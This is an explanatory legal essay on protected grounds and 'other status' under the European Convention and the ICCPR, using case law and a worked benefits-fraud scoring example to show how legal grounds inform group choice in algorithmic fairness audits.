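# Protected grounds in human rights law and the choice of vulnerable groups in algorithmic fairness

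## The two treaties and how a ban on discrimination works

Human rights treaties forbid governments from treating people differently because of characteristics such as sex, race or religion without a good reason. Lawyers call such a characteristic a protected ground, and a group defined by it, such as women or Muslims, a protected group. The main treaties are decades older than the software that now helps officials decide whom to police or which benefit claims to check. Researchers and auditors who test this software for unfairness must choose which groups to compare, and they often take them from the grounds listed in discrimination law. How well that choice works depends on which grounds are listed and how courts apply them.

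The lists of protected grounds come from two treaties. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), signed in Rome in 1950, binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. The United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), adopted in 1966, binds more than 170 states.

### The lists of grounds

Article 14 of the ECHR secures the Convention's rights "without discrimination on any ground such as" those it lists. Article 1 of Protocol No. 12, an optional protocol added to the Convention in 2000, repeats the list word for word. The ICCPR has its own list, which appears in both Article 2(1) and Article 26.

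| Ground | ECHR Article 14 and Protocol No. 12 | ICCPR Articles 2(1) and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | Yes |
| Race | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | Yes | Yes |
| Language | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes |
| Political or other opinion | Yes | Yes |
| National or social origin | Yes | Yes |
| Association with a national minority | Yes | No |
| Property | Yes | Yes |
| Birth | Yes | Yes |
| Other status | Yes | Yes |

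Only the European list includes association with a national minority; the ICCPR protects members of minorities separately, in Article 27. Neither list names age, disability or sexual orientation. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol No. 12* (2000), the drafters of the protocol considered adding them but decided against it because the words "such as" and "other status" already left the list open, and because naming a few new grounds might suggest that the unnamed ones were not covered. The courts have had to work out the limits of "other status" case by case.

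The Covenant also contains a shorter list. In a public emergency a state may suspend some of its duties, but Article 4 still forbids measures that discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. This list omits national origin, political opinion, property and birth.

### Dependent and free-standing bans

Article 14 covers only the enjoyment of rights that the Convention grants elsewhere, such as respect for private and family life (Article 8) or the protection of property (Article 1 of Protocol No. 1), so an applicant must always tie the complaint to one of those rights. According to the *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a non-binding digest of the case law that staff of the European Court of Human Rights prepared, the facts must fall within the "ambit" of that right, meaning its wider subject area, but the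 state need not have violated it. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, describes Article 14 as usable whenever another Convention right "has been breached", which is a stricter condition than the Court applies.

*E.B. v. France* (2008) shows the difference. The Convention gives nobody a right to adopt a child, but French law let single people adopt, and adoption has a clear connection with family life. The Court could therefore examine the authorities' refusal to let a single lesbian woman adopt under Article 14 together with Article 8, and it found a violation. It can examine discrimination in welfare benefits in the same way, through the right to property.

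Some complaints still fall outside Article 14. Gerards, in *The Right to Equal Treatment and the Prohibition of Discrimination*, gives the example of *Balta v. France* (2018), in which Travellers relied on freedom of movement to challenge a mayor's order against parking caravans. That right belongs only to people lawfully in the country, and the applicants were foreign nationals with no legal right to stay, so they could not rely on Article 14 either.

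Under Protocol No. 12, a discrimination claim does not have to be tied to another Convention right. The Protocol covers "any right set forth by law", including national law, and forbids discrimination by any public authority. According to the Council of Europe report, this includes discretionary decisions, such as granting a subsidy. An official's decision to investigate one benefit recipient but not another fits that description well.

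Fewer than half of the member states have accepted Protocol No. 12. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol No. 12 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* lists twenty ratifications, the latest by Portugal in January 2017. The Netherlands, Spain, Romania and Ukraine are parties. Germany and Italy signed in 2000 but have not ratified, and France and the United Kingdom have not signed. Xenidis describes software that predicted fraud among families receiving benefits in both the Netherlands and France. To challenge such software as discriminatory, a Dutch family can invoke Protocol No. 12 directly, but a French family must first show that its case falls within the ambit of another Convention right.

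Both families can turn to the ICCPR, which has the same pair of provisions. Article 2(1) protects only the enjoyment of the Covenant's own rights, while Article 26 is not limited to those rights. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 18* (1989) calls Article 26 "an autonomous right" that applies "in any field regulated and protected by public authorities". The Committee had already applied it that way in *Broeks v. the Netherlands*, which Petersen's *The implicit taxonomy of the equality jurisprudence* (2021) reviews. Dutch law required women to prove that they were the family's breadwinner before they could receive unemployment benefit. The Committee found a violation even though the Covenant contains no right to unemployment benefit.

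### Who can complain, and about whom

The European Court of Human Rights sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints against states from people who have first gone through the national courts. Its final judgments bind the state concerned, and it can award compensation. It cannot repeal a national law or order an office to switch off software.

The UN Human Rights Committee is a body of eighteen independent experts. It examines the reports that states must submit, publishes general comments on the meaning of the Covenant, and decides individual complaints against states that have accepted a further treaty, the Optional Protocol. The Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) confirms that only individuals, or people acting for them, can bring such a complaint. The Committee's decisions carry authority but lack the binding force of a judgment. Neither body can start a case by itself, which is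 a weakness where software is concerned. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, Xenidis notes that people the authorities had wrongly accused struggled to find out why the system had classed them as fraudsters.

Only a state can be the defendant before either body, so a complaint about a bank or an insurer has to be that the state failed to protect people from it. In *Danilenkov and Others v. Russia* (2009), an employer dismissed striking trade union members, and the Strasbourg Court held Russia responsible because its legal system had given them no effective protection against discrimination. The UN Human Rights Committee similarly holds that the Covenant has no direct effect between private parties, but that a state can violate it by failing to use due diligence to prevent, punish or redress harm caused by private parties.

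Protocol No. 12 goes no further than this and may not go as far. The Council of Europe report rejects any general duty to prevent all private discrimination. At most, it accepts a duty in areas that the law normally regulates, such as access to work, restaurants, medical care and utilities. The Court has not yet applied the protocol to such a case. When a public office buys its scoring software from a company, the decisions it makes with that software are still its own, so they are not private acts.

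Separately, the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Where Charter rights correspond to Convention rights, the Charter must give at least the same protection. The EU equality directives cover fewer grounds (sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation), but they require national law to impose duties on private employers and, for some grounds, on sellers of goods and services.

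### The test, step by step

None of these provisions forbids every difference in treatment. Income tax treats high earners differently from low earners, and Gerards observes that few people find that unacceptable. The Court assesses in stages whether a difference has "an objective and reasonable justification".

An applicant must first identify a ground, because Article 14 covers only differences in treatment based on an identifiable characteristic or "status". Inconsistent treatment by an official is not enough on its own.

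Then the applicant needs a comparator, a person or group in a relevantly similar situation. The two need not be identical, and whether they are similar enough depends on the rule in dispute. The European Court of Human Rights has compared prisoners awaiting trial with convicted prisoners when the issue was conjugal visits (*Varnas v. Lithuania*, 2013), but declined to compare them when the issue was whether they kept their social security benefits (*P.C. v. Ireland*, 2022). If the comparison fails, the case ends before the state has to give any reasons. This happened in *Shylina v. Ukraine* (2024), where the Court held that internally displaced people were not in a relevantly similar situation to other recipients of social benefits. The outcome depends heavily on the criterion the judges choose for the comparison. Gerards describes a French magazine publisher who complained that television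 could show tobacco logos on Formula 1 cars while the press could not print them. The Court chose technical means as the criterion and rejected the comparison because magazines could blur a logo and broadcasters, at the time, could not.

The third element is a difference in treatment or in effect that lacks sufficient justification. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment based on a protected ground, such as Latvia's blanket ban on prison leave for men in closed prisons (*Ēcis v. Latvia*, 2019). Indirect discrimination is a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), every child sat the same ability tests, but the designers had the majority population in mind, and a disproportionate number of Roma children were placed in special schools as a result. The Court found discrimination without requiring any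 intent to discriminate. It can also find discrimination when a state treats people alike even though their situations differ significantly. Greece violated Article 14 by barring a man from the accountancy profession over a criminal conviction without considering that he had been convicted for refusing, because of his religion, to wear military uniform (*Thlimmenos v. Greece*, 2000).

The state must then justify the difference in treatment by naming a legitimate aim and showing a link between the two. Many aims qualify, including national security and economic stability in a crisis. Administrative convenience was not enough in *Darby v. Sweden* (1990), where the government defended denying non-residents a church tax exemption partly by arguing that including them would complicate the procedure. Tradition and prevailing social attitudes cannot justify a difference based on sex.

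The last step is proportionality, which requires a reasonable relationship between the aim and the means. States have some latitude here, which the Court calls the margin of appreciation. It varies with the subject and, above all, with the ground. The state must offer "very weighty reasons" for a difference in treatment based on what lawyers call a suspect ground. The test is stricter still for ethnic origin. In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), a case about a Chechen man whom officials had refused entry to a neighbouring region, the Court held that no difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin can be justified in a contemporary democratic society.

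The UN Human Rights Committee uses a shorter test. It defines discrimination as a distinction on one of the grounds that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights, and it accepts distinctions whose criteria are reasonable and objective and whose aim is legitimate under the Covenant. Petersen considers this formula too vague to decide cases, and his best evidence is a pair of decisions about conscientious objectors. The Committee allowed Finland to make objectors serve 16 months instead of 8 to test their sincerity, but later ruled against France for doubling the length of service for the same reason, without explaining the change. It has been equally inconsistent on indirect discrimination, which it recognised in a 2003 case against Austria but did not address in 2007, when a South African complained that a general ban on cannabis burdened his religion.

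The Committee's outcomes are more consistent than its reasoning. Petersen coded all 83 communications, excluding repeats, in which the Committee ruled on the substance of an equality complaint up to the end of 2019. The best predictor of a violation was whether the state had drawn its distinction on a suspect ground, such as sex, citizenship or political opinion. This gives some support to starting a fairness test from legal grounds, because in practice the ground has a large influence on the outcome.

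### A benefits office, in numbers

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or supports the officials who make them. Some systems follow rules that a programmer wrote, and others learn patterns from past data. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes an early example from a British medical school in the 1980s. An employee wrote a program to reproduce the human selectors' choices, so he gave applicants negative points for being female or non-Caucasian. The Commission for Racial Equality, then the British regulator, concluded that the school had discriminated illegally.

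That case was easy because the protected ground appeared in the code. Usually an investigator has only the results. Group fairness measures describe those results with statistics that an auditor computes separately for two or more groups and then compares. Suppose a benefits office uses software to score 10,000 recipients for fraud risk and investigates those with the highest scores. Suppose also that 5% of recipients in each group actually commit fraud.

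| | Born abroad | Born in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Recipients who commit fraud (5%) | 100 | 400 |
| Innocent recipients | 1,900 | 7,600 |
| Investigations | 300 | 400 |
| Investigations that find fraud | 60 | 120 |
| Investigations of innocent people | 240 | 280 |
| **Selection rate** | 15% | 5% |
| **False positive rate** | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| **Share of investigations that find fraud** | 20% | 30% |

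The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out, which is 300 of 2,000 in one group and 400 of 8,000 in the other. The false positive rate is the share of a group's innocent members whom the system picks out, which is 240 of 1,900 and 280 of 7,600. The last row, which computer scientists call precision, is the number of fraud cases found divided by the number of investigations.

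All three measures look bad for the office. Recipients born abroad are three times as likely to face an investigation, and innocent ones more than three times as likely, although fraud is equally common in both groups. Investigations of people born abroad also turn up fraud less often. A real office would know less than this table shows. Its files would show the selection rates and the share of investigations that find fraud, but not the false positive rate, which depends on how many recipients are innocent. To learn that, the office would also have to check a random sample of recipients.

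This does not show whether the office has discriminated, because very different systems could produce the same table. One system might add points to the score for a foreign birthplace. That is a difference in treatment based on the characteristic itself, and if the Court regarded birthplace as ethnic origin in substance, the office would have almost no room to justify the difference. Another system might ignore birthplace and add points for frequent changes of address, which are more common among people born abroad. The complaint would then be one of indirect discrimination, and the office could try to show that changes of address help it find fraud. A third system might flag everyone with a foreign pension because the office cannot verify foreign income automatically. The office would then argue that people with and without such pensions are not in a comparable situation for this check,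 and it might win on that point alone.

Choosing a measure also means choosing whom to compare, which is a legal choice. A selection rate compares all recipients in one group with all recipients in another. A false positive rate compares only the innocent people in each group, which is closer to how a person who has done nothing wrong would frame the complaint. Neither treaty prescribes a statistic, so a lawyer would have to argue for one of these comparisons, as with any other comparator.

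Preventing fraud would almost certainly count as a legitimate aim, so the remaining question is proportionality. The answer may depend most on how an investigation affects the person selected, which the table doesn't show. The selection rates would be 15% and 5% whether an investigation meant a letter asking for a bank statement or months without payments while an official looked into the file.

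## What counts as a protected ground, and the meaning of "other status"

Both treaties list sex and religion as protected grounds, but neither lists most of the information a fraud-scoring program uses. Someone whom the program marks as risky because of a postcode has to argue either that the postcode stands in for a listed ground, such as race, or that living there is itself an "other status". If both arguments fail, Article 14 does not apply and the state does not have to give its reasons. The European Court of Human Rights has spent half a century deciding what counts as a status, and its answers are not very consistent.

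### From military rank to prison sentences

In 1976 the Court took two different positions on the meaning of "status". In *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands*, conscripts complained that military penalties varied with rank. The Court called the list in Article 14 illustrative and held that the word "status" was wide enough to include rank. The French text is wider still, since *toute autre situation* means "any other situation". In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark*, parents complained that the law let children skip religious instruction but not sex education. This time the Court required "a personal characteristic ('status') by which persons or groups of persons are distinguishable". The complaint failed because the law distinguished between school subjects rather than groups of people.

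The Court went on to apply both positions. In *Rasmussen v. Denmark* (1984), where a father faced a time limit for contesting paternity that did not bind the mother, the Court saw no need to identify the ground. In *Gerger v. Turkey* (1999), the ground was decisive. Turkish law made people convicted of terrorism offences wait longer for parole, and the Court held that the law distinguished between types of offence by their gravity, not between groups of people. It similarly rejected the complaint in *Magee v. the United Kingdom* (2000). People under arrest had different procedural rights in Northern Ireland than in England and Wales, and the Court attributed this difference to geography, not to personal characteristics.

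The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, tried to reconcile the two positions in *Carson and Others v The United Kingdom* (2010). Thirteen people had earned British state pensions and then emigrated to South Africa, Australia or Canada. Their pensions stayed frozen, while those of people who stayed in Britain rose with inflation. The judges cited both *Kjeldsen* and *Engel* and held that place of residence is an aspect of personal status. They distinguished *Magee* because each region in that case had its own law, whereas in *Carson* a single pensions law treated people differently according to where they lived.

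The pensioners still lost, because the majority did not consider them to be in a relevantly similar situation to pensioners in Britain. The dissenting judges (opinion reproduced in the legal database Lexploria) replied that the groups differed only in their place of residence, which the Court had just accepted as a status. Their objection has force, because recognising a ground does little for applicants if judges can then use the same ground to reject the comparison.

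A few months later the Court accepted a much less obvious status. Sean Clift was serving 18 years in an English prison when the Parole Board recommended his release and the minister refused. The minister had no such power over prisoners serving fixed terms of less than 15 years or life sentences. In *Clift, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* (2006), the House of Lords took the view that the treatment a person complains of cannot also define that person's status. Without the parole rules, nobody would have thought of prisoners serving 15 years or more as a separate category. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Right to Equality*, the British government made a similar argument in Strasbourg, contrasting personal characteristics with a classification that resulted from the law or the prisoner's own conduct.

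The Strasbourg judges disagreed in *Clift v The United Kingdom* (2010), holding that a prisoner serving a fixed term of 15 years or more did have a status. They considered all the circumstances, especially the right at stake. A parole scheme that varies with sentence length could lead to arbitrary detention, which Article 5 exists to prevent, so the state should have to justify it. They also observed that sentence length depends on more than the gravity of the offence, since it can reflect the sentencing judge's assessment of the risk the prisoner poses to the public. Even so, *Clift* is hard to distinguish from *Gerger*.

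*Bah v. the United Kingdom* (2011) confirmed that "other status" can include a status conferred by law. A council had refused a homeless mother priority for housing because her son was subject to immigration control. The Court accepted immigration status as an "other status", even though people have some choice about it, but found the refusal justified.

### The ground or the justification

Gerards (2013), in *The Discrimination Grounds of Article 14 of the European Convention*, argued that the Court had followed two parallel lines of case law since the 1970s. Sometimes it examines the ground and rejects the complaint if the ground is not personal enough. At other times it barely looks at the ground and mainly considers whether the state had a good reason for the difference in treatment.

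Gerards's best evidence comes from 2010, when the Court used three different approaches. In *Clift*, it weighed all the circumstances. In *Springett and Others v. the United Kingdom*, pensioners could not claim a winter fuel payment because they had left the country before Britain introduced it, while people who had already acquired the payment could take it abroad. The Court held that having acquired a right to a benefit was not a status, because it was neither innate nor connected to "a core or personal belief or choice". In *Peterka v. the Czech Republic*, which concerned the length and type of an employment contract, the Court asked whether the ground resembled those listed in Article 14 and in the EU Charter, and decided it did not. Gerards points out that an EU directive does protect people on fixed-term contracts.

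Later cases were also inconsistent. In *Raviv v. Austria* (2012), a pension scheme for victims of Nazi persecution counted years of study abroad but not years of raising children abroad. The Court found no difference based on personal status, although the complaint looks very much like one about sex. Gerards objects that almost every discriminatory law sets different rules for different situations, so the same reasoning would have been enough to reject the complaint in *Carson* too. Yet in *Maggio and Others v. Italy* (2011), the Court examined a difference between people whose pension disputes had ended before a new law and people whose disputes had not, without asking what the ground was. It has also examined complaints from companies and political parties, which have no personal characteristics in any ordinary sense.

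Gerards saw some promise in *Laduna v. Slovakia* (2011), where the Court described detention on remand as "inextricably bound up with the individual's personal circumstances and existence". The Court had already said this of convicted prisoners in *Shelley v The United Kingdom* (2008), adding that it did not matter that the state imposes the status or that it is usually temporary. But the Court never made the phrase its general test. She considers both approaches defensible and wants the Court to choose one. The choice depends on the purpose of Article 14. If it is to stop arbitrary treatment, the ground hardly matters, but if it is to protect people from disadvantage because of who they are, judges need a way to tell which grounds count.

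The Court has since interpreted "other status" more generously, but it has not settled what the term covers. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide to Article 14, the term has a wide meaning and is not limited to innate or inherent characteristics. It covers height and weight, membership of the Freemasons, police rank and past work for the KGB, but not fishing rights in a particular area or having an account with a State bank. The guide's examples about timing are especially hard to reconcile. In *Maggio*, when the authorities settled a pension claim could be a ground. In *Springett*, whether someone had acquired a benefit before emigrating could not, and in *Abo v. Estonia* (2024), neither could whether someone had applied for an identity document before or after a change of official practice.

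Weak complaints can also fail at a later stage. In *Tulokas and Taipale v. Finland* (2025), retired taxpayers alleged discrimination based on age, a well-established status. Their complaint failed because the Court found that they were not comparable to people who paid tax on a salary.

### British judges and the benefit cap

The British courts have had to apply this case law and have gradually stopped resisting it. In *Stott* (2018), a prisoner serving an extended sentence had to wait longer for parole than other prisoners with fixed terms. The barristers' magazine Counsel reported that the UK Supreme Court accepted the type of sentence as an "other status", departing from the House of Lords' ruling in *Clift*, but dismissed the appeal because the difference in treatment was justified.

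That left open how narrowly an applicant can draw a status. The question arose in a challenge to the benefit cap, which limits the total welfare benefits a household can receive. From 2016 the limit for families was £23,000 a year in London and £20,000 elsewhere, but a lone parent who worked at least 16 hours a week was exempt. Lone parents of children under two said that working those hours was much harder for them because the state provided no free childcare for children of that age. When their case reached the Supreme Court in 2019, Lady Hale thought that lone parenthood was a status and could be subdivided by the age of the child. Lord Carnwath accepted lone parents as a group but doubted that those with children under two had a separate status. He assumed that they did because the Strasbourg court had not decided the point, but the claimants lost because the court found the difference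 in treatment justified.

In *SC* (2021), a challenge to the rule that limited child tax credit and Universal Credit to two children per family, the Supreme Court treated the question of status as a minor one. Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, wrote that "status" merely refers to the ground of the difference in treatment, and that the European Court of Human Rights has seldom found it missing.

The European Court of Human Rights came close to the same view in *Case of D.A. and R.A. v. the United Kingdom* (2026), brought by one of the mothers and her child. The British government argued that being a lone parent of a child under two was a temporary combination of acquired characteristics, with no significance apart from the alleged discrimination. The Court rejected every part of this argument. It had previously found discrimination based on a combination of characteristics and had accepted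 temporary statuses, and it repeated from *Clift* that its case law does not clearly support the idea that a status must have independent significance.

The judgment keeps the status requirement, since the Court still refers to a personal characteristic that distinguishes people from each other. But it removes most of the arguments that states have used against unusual grounds. A request to refer the case to the Grand Chamber was pending in July 2026.

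### The UN committees

The UN Human Rights Committee has never properly defined "other status". Its General Comment No. 18 repeats the Covenant's list of grounds without explaining the term, so the meaning has to come from the Committee's decisions on individual complaints.

In *Gueye v. France* (1989), 743 retired Senegalese soldiers of the French army complained that France had frozen their pensions while those of French veterans kept rising. The Committee noted that the Covenant does not list nationality, found no evidence of racial discrimination, and held that nationality acquired at independence was an "other status". It ruled against France because the soldiers had earned their pensions through the same service as the French veterans. The facts are close to those of *Carson*, but the Committee compared the pensioners by their service rather than by where they now lived.

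In *Love v. Australia* (2003), the Committee accepted that a distinction based on age could amount to discrimination on the ground of "other status". A state-owned airline had made its pilots retire at 60. The Committee found no violation, because the rule served flight safety and reflected international aviation standards at the time.

The Committee sometimes rejects a complaint because no status is involved. In *B. d. B. v. the Netherlands* (1989), the owners of a physiotherapy practice objected to the social insurance contributions the authorities demanded. The Committee declared the complaint inadmissible because they had not claimed to belong to any identifiably distinct category. In *Šimůnek v. the Czech Republic* (1995), by contrast, the Committee considered a Czech law that returned confiscated property only to citizens living in the country. It found these conditions unreasonable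 without classifying citizenship or residence as a status. Gerards's criticism of the Strasbourg court would apply to the Committee too.

The fullest explanation of "other status" comes from the UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the ICCPR's sister treaty, whose list also ends with those words. In General Comment No. 20 (2009), the committee called for a flexible approach that covers grounds comparable to the listed ones, especially where they reflect the experience of groups that have suffered marginalisation. Its examples include disability, age, nationality, health, place of residence, and economic and social situation. The comment does not bind the Strasbourg Court, but the Court takes account of how other bodies interpret international law. The inclusion of economic situation matters for software because many of the features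 in a scoring model describe how much money people have and how they handle it.

### Levels of scrutiny

Recognising a status only obliges the state to give reasons for a distinction, and how strong those reasons must be depends largely on the status. In *D.A. and R.A.* the Court explained that states have very little room to treat people differently because of an inherent or immutable characteristic such as race or sex, or because of nationality alone. They also need very weighty reasons to restrict the fundamental rights of a particularly vulnerable group that has suffered considerable discrimination in the past, whether or not its members could change the characteristic. The Court has included groups defined by sex, race, sexual orientation and disability in this category. It is suspicious of such distinctions because old prejudice may have led legislators to rely on stereotypes instead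 of assessing people individually.

States have more latitude with most of the grounds the Court has recognised under "other status". The Court has never treated age like sex or race. In *Ferrero Quintana v. Spain* (2024) it upheld an age limit of 35 for new police officers and noted that the applicant did not belong to a vulnerable group. In *Bah* it held that differences in treatment based on immigration status require less justification than those based on nationality, because immigration status involves an element of choice.

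How strictly the Court reviews a difference in treatment also depends on the subject of the case. In economic and social policy, it generally accepts a legislature's choice unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation", which an applicant can rarely show. Courts have disagreed for years about how far this lenient standard applies to discrimination. In *J.D. and A v. the United Kingdom* (2019), a case about a cut in housing benefit for tenants with spare rooms, the Court confined it to transitional measures that correct an existing inequality. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in *SC* and considered that the standard could apply to welfare benefits generally, even where the difference in treatment is based on a suspect ground.

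Graham and Sandner (2026), in *DA and RA v the United Kingdom*, describe how the Strasbourg Court later changed part of this approach. In *D.A. and R.A.* the Court wrote that it had "usually" confined the standard to transitional measures, a word it had not used in the 2019 judgment. It now allows this standard, the most lenient form of review, in welfare cases generally, but still not where a suspect ground means the state needs very weighty reasons.

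The benefit-cap case shows that a claimant may gain little by establishing a status if it is not a suspect ground. The mother and child established a status and showed that their situation differed significantly from that of other people under the cap, because free childcare started only at age two. The Court still ruled against them unanimously. It saw no evidence that lone parents of very young children had historically suffered exclusion, so it applied the lenient standard. Parliament had considered and rejected an exemption for people caring for children under two, and other help was available, such as partial refunds of childcare costs and discretionary housing payments.

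Graham and Sandner criticise the Court for checking only whether the government's reasoning was rational. They object that it did not weigh the harm to these families against the policy's small effect on employment, or ask whether a milder measure would have worked. The criticism seems fair about the harm, which the judgment discusses very briefly. But if courts reweighed every welfare budget, they would soon be setting those budgets themselves.

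The applicants' choice of ground may have weakened their case. The Court pointed out that they had not alleged indirect discrimination on grounds of sex, although most lone parents are women. That claim might also have failed, since the UK Supreme Court had rejected an earlier challenge to the cap on behalf of women by three votes to two. But it would have raised the question of whether the state needed very weighty reasons to justify the cap. The choice of group matters in a fairness test for the same reason. An auditor could measure the effect of a benefits rule on lone parents or on women and describe much the same harm, but the state would be under more pressure to justify the effect on women.

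A suspect ground does not by itself decide the outcome. *Savickis and Others v. Latvia* (2022) concerned a difference in pensions based on nationality, a ground that normally calls for very weighty reasons, but the Grand Chamber allowed Latvia a wide margin of appreciation on the facts and found no violation. The UN Human Rights Committee has no formal levels of scrutiny, but Petersen found that suspect grounds carry weight there too.

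### Features that software uses

Neither body has ruled on whether a scoring model's inputs are statuses, so the answers have to be inferred from older cases on other subjects. The table gives the likely result under Article 14 for five features, assuming that a public authority uses each of them to decide whom to investigate.

| Feature | Closest cases | Is it a status? | What the answer rests on |
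|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | *Carson*, *Magee* | Very probably | Case law on residence |
| Browser type | *Springett*, *Shylina* | Probably not | Inference |
| Dog ownership | *Springett*, *Danilenkov* | Uncertain | Inference |
| Credit history | *Clift*, *Bah* | Probably | Inference |
| High risk score | *Clift*, *D.A. and R.A.*, *Petrov* | Arguable | Inference |

Postcode is the easiest of the five. Like *Carson*, *Aleksandr Aleksandrov v. Russia* (2018) concerned residence. A Russian court refused a man a non-custodial sentence because his permanent home was outside the region, and the Strasbourg court found no legitimate aim or reasonable justification for the difference in treatment. A national benefits office that adds risk points for certain postcodes is applying a single rule that treats people differently according to where they live, as in *Carson*. *Magee* would help the state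 only if different areas had different rules, for example if one city used scoring software and a neighbouring city did not. But residence is not a suspect ground, so the office could probably defend the points by showing that they helped it find fraud.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance when a customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. An apartment number is part of an address, but the letter is less clearly an aspect of personal status, so it may not count as "other status". A complaint would also have to hold the state responsible for failing to regulate the insurers.

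The case for treating browser type as a status is weaker. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a shop that charges users of a certain browser more because those users are less attentive to prices. A public equivalent would be a tax office that treats returns sent from an outdated browser as suspicious. A browser is neither innate nor a core personal choice in the sense of *Springett*, and it lacks the resemblance to the listed grounds that *Peterka* required. The nearest comparison is *Shylina v. Ukraine* (2024), where having or not having an account with a State bank did not count as a status. Anyone relying on that ruling should also check *Cherkasov and Kuzin v. Ukraine*, a judgment of October 2026. The European Court of Human Rights' running list of selected cases, *Article 14 and Article 1 of Protocol No. 12*, describes it as concerning displaced people who lost their pension payments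 because they had not opened an account at a designated State bank.

The best argument for the browser user comes from *Clift*, where the Court accepted an unusual ground because the right at stake was so important. If a browser helped determine who stayed in prison, the Court might well require the state to give its reasons. It is much less likely to do so if the only consequence is a request for an extra tax form.

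Dog ownership is arguably an "other status", but the case is unclear. Many owners would call keeping a dog a personal choice that reflects how they live, and the Court has accepted chosen affiliations such as trade union membership, the ground in *Danilenkov*. A government would answer that a dog is a possession, closer to the fishing rights that the Court declined to treat as a status in *Alatulkkila and Others v. Finland* (2005). The question has little practical importance for a measure such as a dog tax, which a state could easily justify, but it would matter more if software counted owning a dog as a sign of undeclared income.

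Credit history is a stronger candidate. It results from a person's own conduct and from rules that lenders and legislators write, but *Clift* and *Bah* suggest that neither origin disqualifies it. It also follows people from one decision to the next and affects where they can live and what they can buy, so the phrase from *Shelley* about personal circumstances and existence fits it well. General Comment No. 20 also supports including it by naming economic and social situation. The main obstacle is *Springett*, since a government could call a missed payment a mere financial fact, like not having acquired a benefit. Even if credit history counted as a status, courts would review the difference in treatment leniently, and a lender or welfare office can usually argue that past debts are some evidence of future ones.

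Many systems use a combination of dozens of features. After *D.A. and R.A.*, a combination can be a status, but lone parenthood and the age of a child are facts that anyone would recognise. Extending the reasoning to a group that exists only as a region in a statistical model, such as people with a short tenancy, an old browser and two recent changes of job, would be a considerable step.

### Whether a risk score can be a status

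The hardest case is a person who knows only that the software gave them a high score, and not which features it used. The system they are complaining about produced that score. On the House of Lords' reasoning in 2006, the claim would fail because the treatment cannot define the status.

The Strasbourg court abandoned that reasoning in *Clift* and in *D.A. and R.A.*, and it went further in March 2026 in *Petrov v. the Republic of Moldova* (European Court of Human Rights, 2026), a case about an informal caste system among prisoners. In 2009 other inmates had demoted the applicant to the lowest caste, the "pariahs". He had to keep to the walls when he moved around the prison, could not touch anyone from a higher caste, collected his food separately and did menial work. The prison authorities knew and did nothing effective. The Court held that no difference in treatment based on forced membership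 of such a caste could be objectively justified. It thus applied the strictest review that Article 14 allows to a status that consisted almost entirely of how others treated him.

*Clift* is a better analogy for risk scores than *Petrov*. In *Clift*, a judge set the sentence, partly by assessing the prisoner's danger to the public, and the parole rules then attached consequences to it. A benefits office does something similar when it calculates a score and treats people above a threshold differently, except that the same office takes both steps. *Petrov* is not a precedent for risk scores because it concerned degrading treatment, and because the caste was a social institution with its own names and rules that every prisoner knew about, whereas a score may be a number in a file that only software uses.

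If simply being selected for an investigation counted as a status, every official decision would create its own ground and the requirement of a status would mean nothing. A plausible limit is that the score must be used for more than one decision. Someone whom an office scores once and investigates once has little more than a complaint about that investigation. But if the score stays on file for years and leads the office to delay payments, refuse advances and warn other agencies, the person belongs to a category that the state has made and keeps using. No court has drawn this line, but it would fit both *Clift* and the Court's concern in *Gerger* that a distinction should be between people.

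A government could also argue that the score ranks claims rather than claimants, just as Turkish law distinguished between offences. That argument would be persuasive if the score depended only on the claim form, for example on whether the figures add up, but much less so if it drew on the claimant's address, family and past debts.

If the applicant wins this argument, the comparison would be between people with high and low scores, and the state would say that the two groups differ because the score measures their risk of fraud. In the imaginary benefits office of the previous section, 180 of the 700 people investigated had committed fraud, or 26%. Among the 9,300 people not investigated, the rate was 3.4%. Those figures would support the state's argument, and under lenient review they might be enough to justify an ordinary check of documents. They would be a much weaker justification for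 stopping payments at once, because 520 of the 700 had not committed fraud.

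## Race, national origin, language, religion and opinion

Both treaties list race, language and religion by name, so a person whom software marks down because of one of them does not have to argue that it counts as "other status". Disputes are about what the words cover and how to prove that the ground affected the result. Proving this often requires data that nobody has collected.

### Race, colour and ethnic origin

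The European Court of Human Rights treats race and ethnicity as overlapping ideas. According to the Court's guide, race comes from the idea of classifying humans biologically by features such as skin colour, while ethnicity refers to social groups with a common nationality, tribe, religion, language or culture. The Court regards discrimination based on ethnic origin as a form of racial discrimination. It also protects people whose ethnicity others have mistaken, and people who suffer because of someone else's ethnicity, such as a woman whom attackers targeted because her partner was Roma (*Škorjanec v. Croatia*, 2017).

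*Timishev*, in which officials refused a Chechen man entry to a neighbouring region, shows why perceived ethnicity matters. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Timishev v. Russia*, the checkpoint officers were following an oral instruction from the Interior Ministry to admit nobody of Chechen origin. Russian identity papers did not state ethnicity, so the officers had to rely on other signs. The Court observed that the order therefore also kept out people who merely seemed Chechen.

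The absolute ban from that case covers only differences in treatment based "exclusively or to a decisive extent" on ethnic origin. Whether ethnicity may be used as a minor factor is therefore still open to argument, especially when officials say it helps them predict something else.

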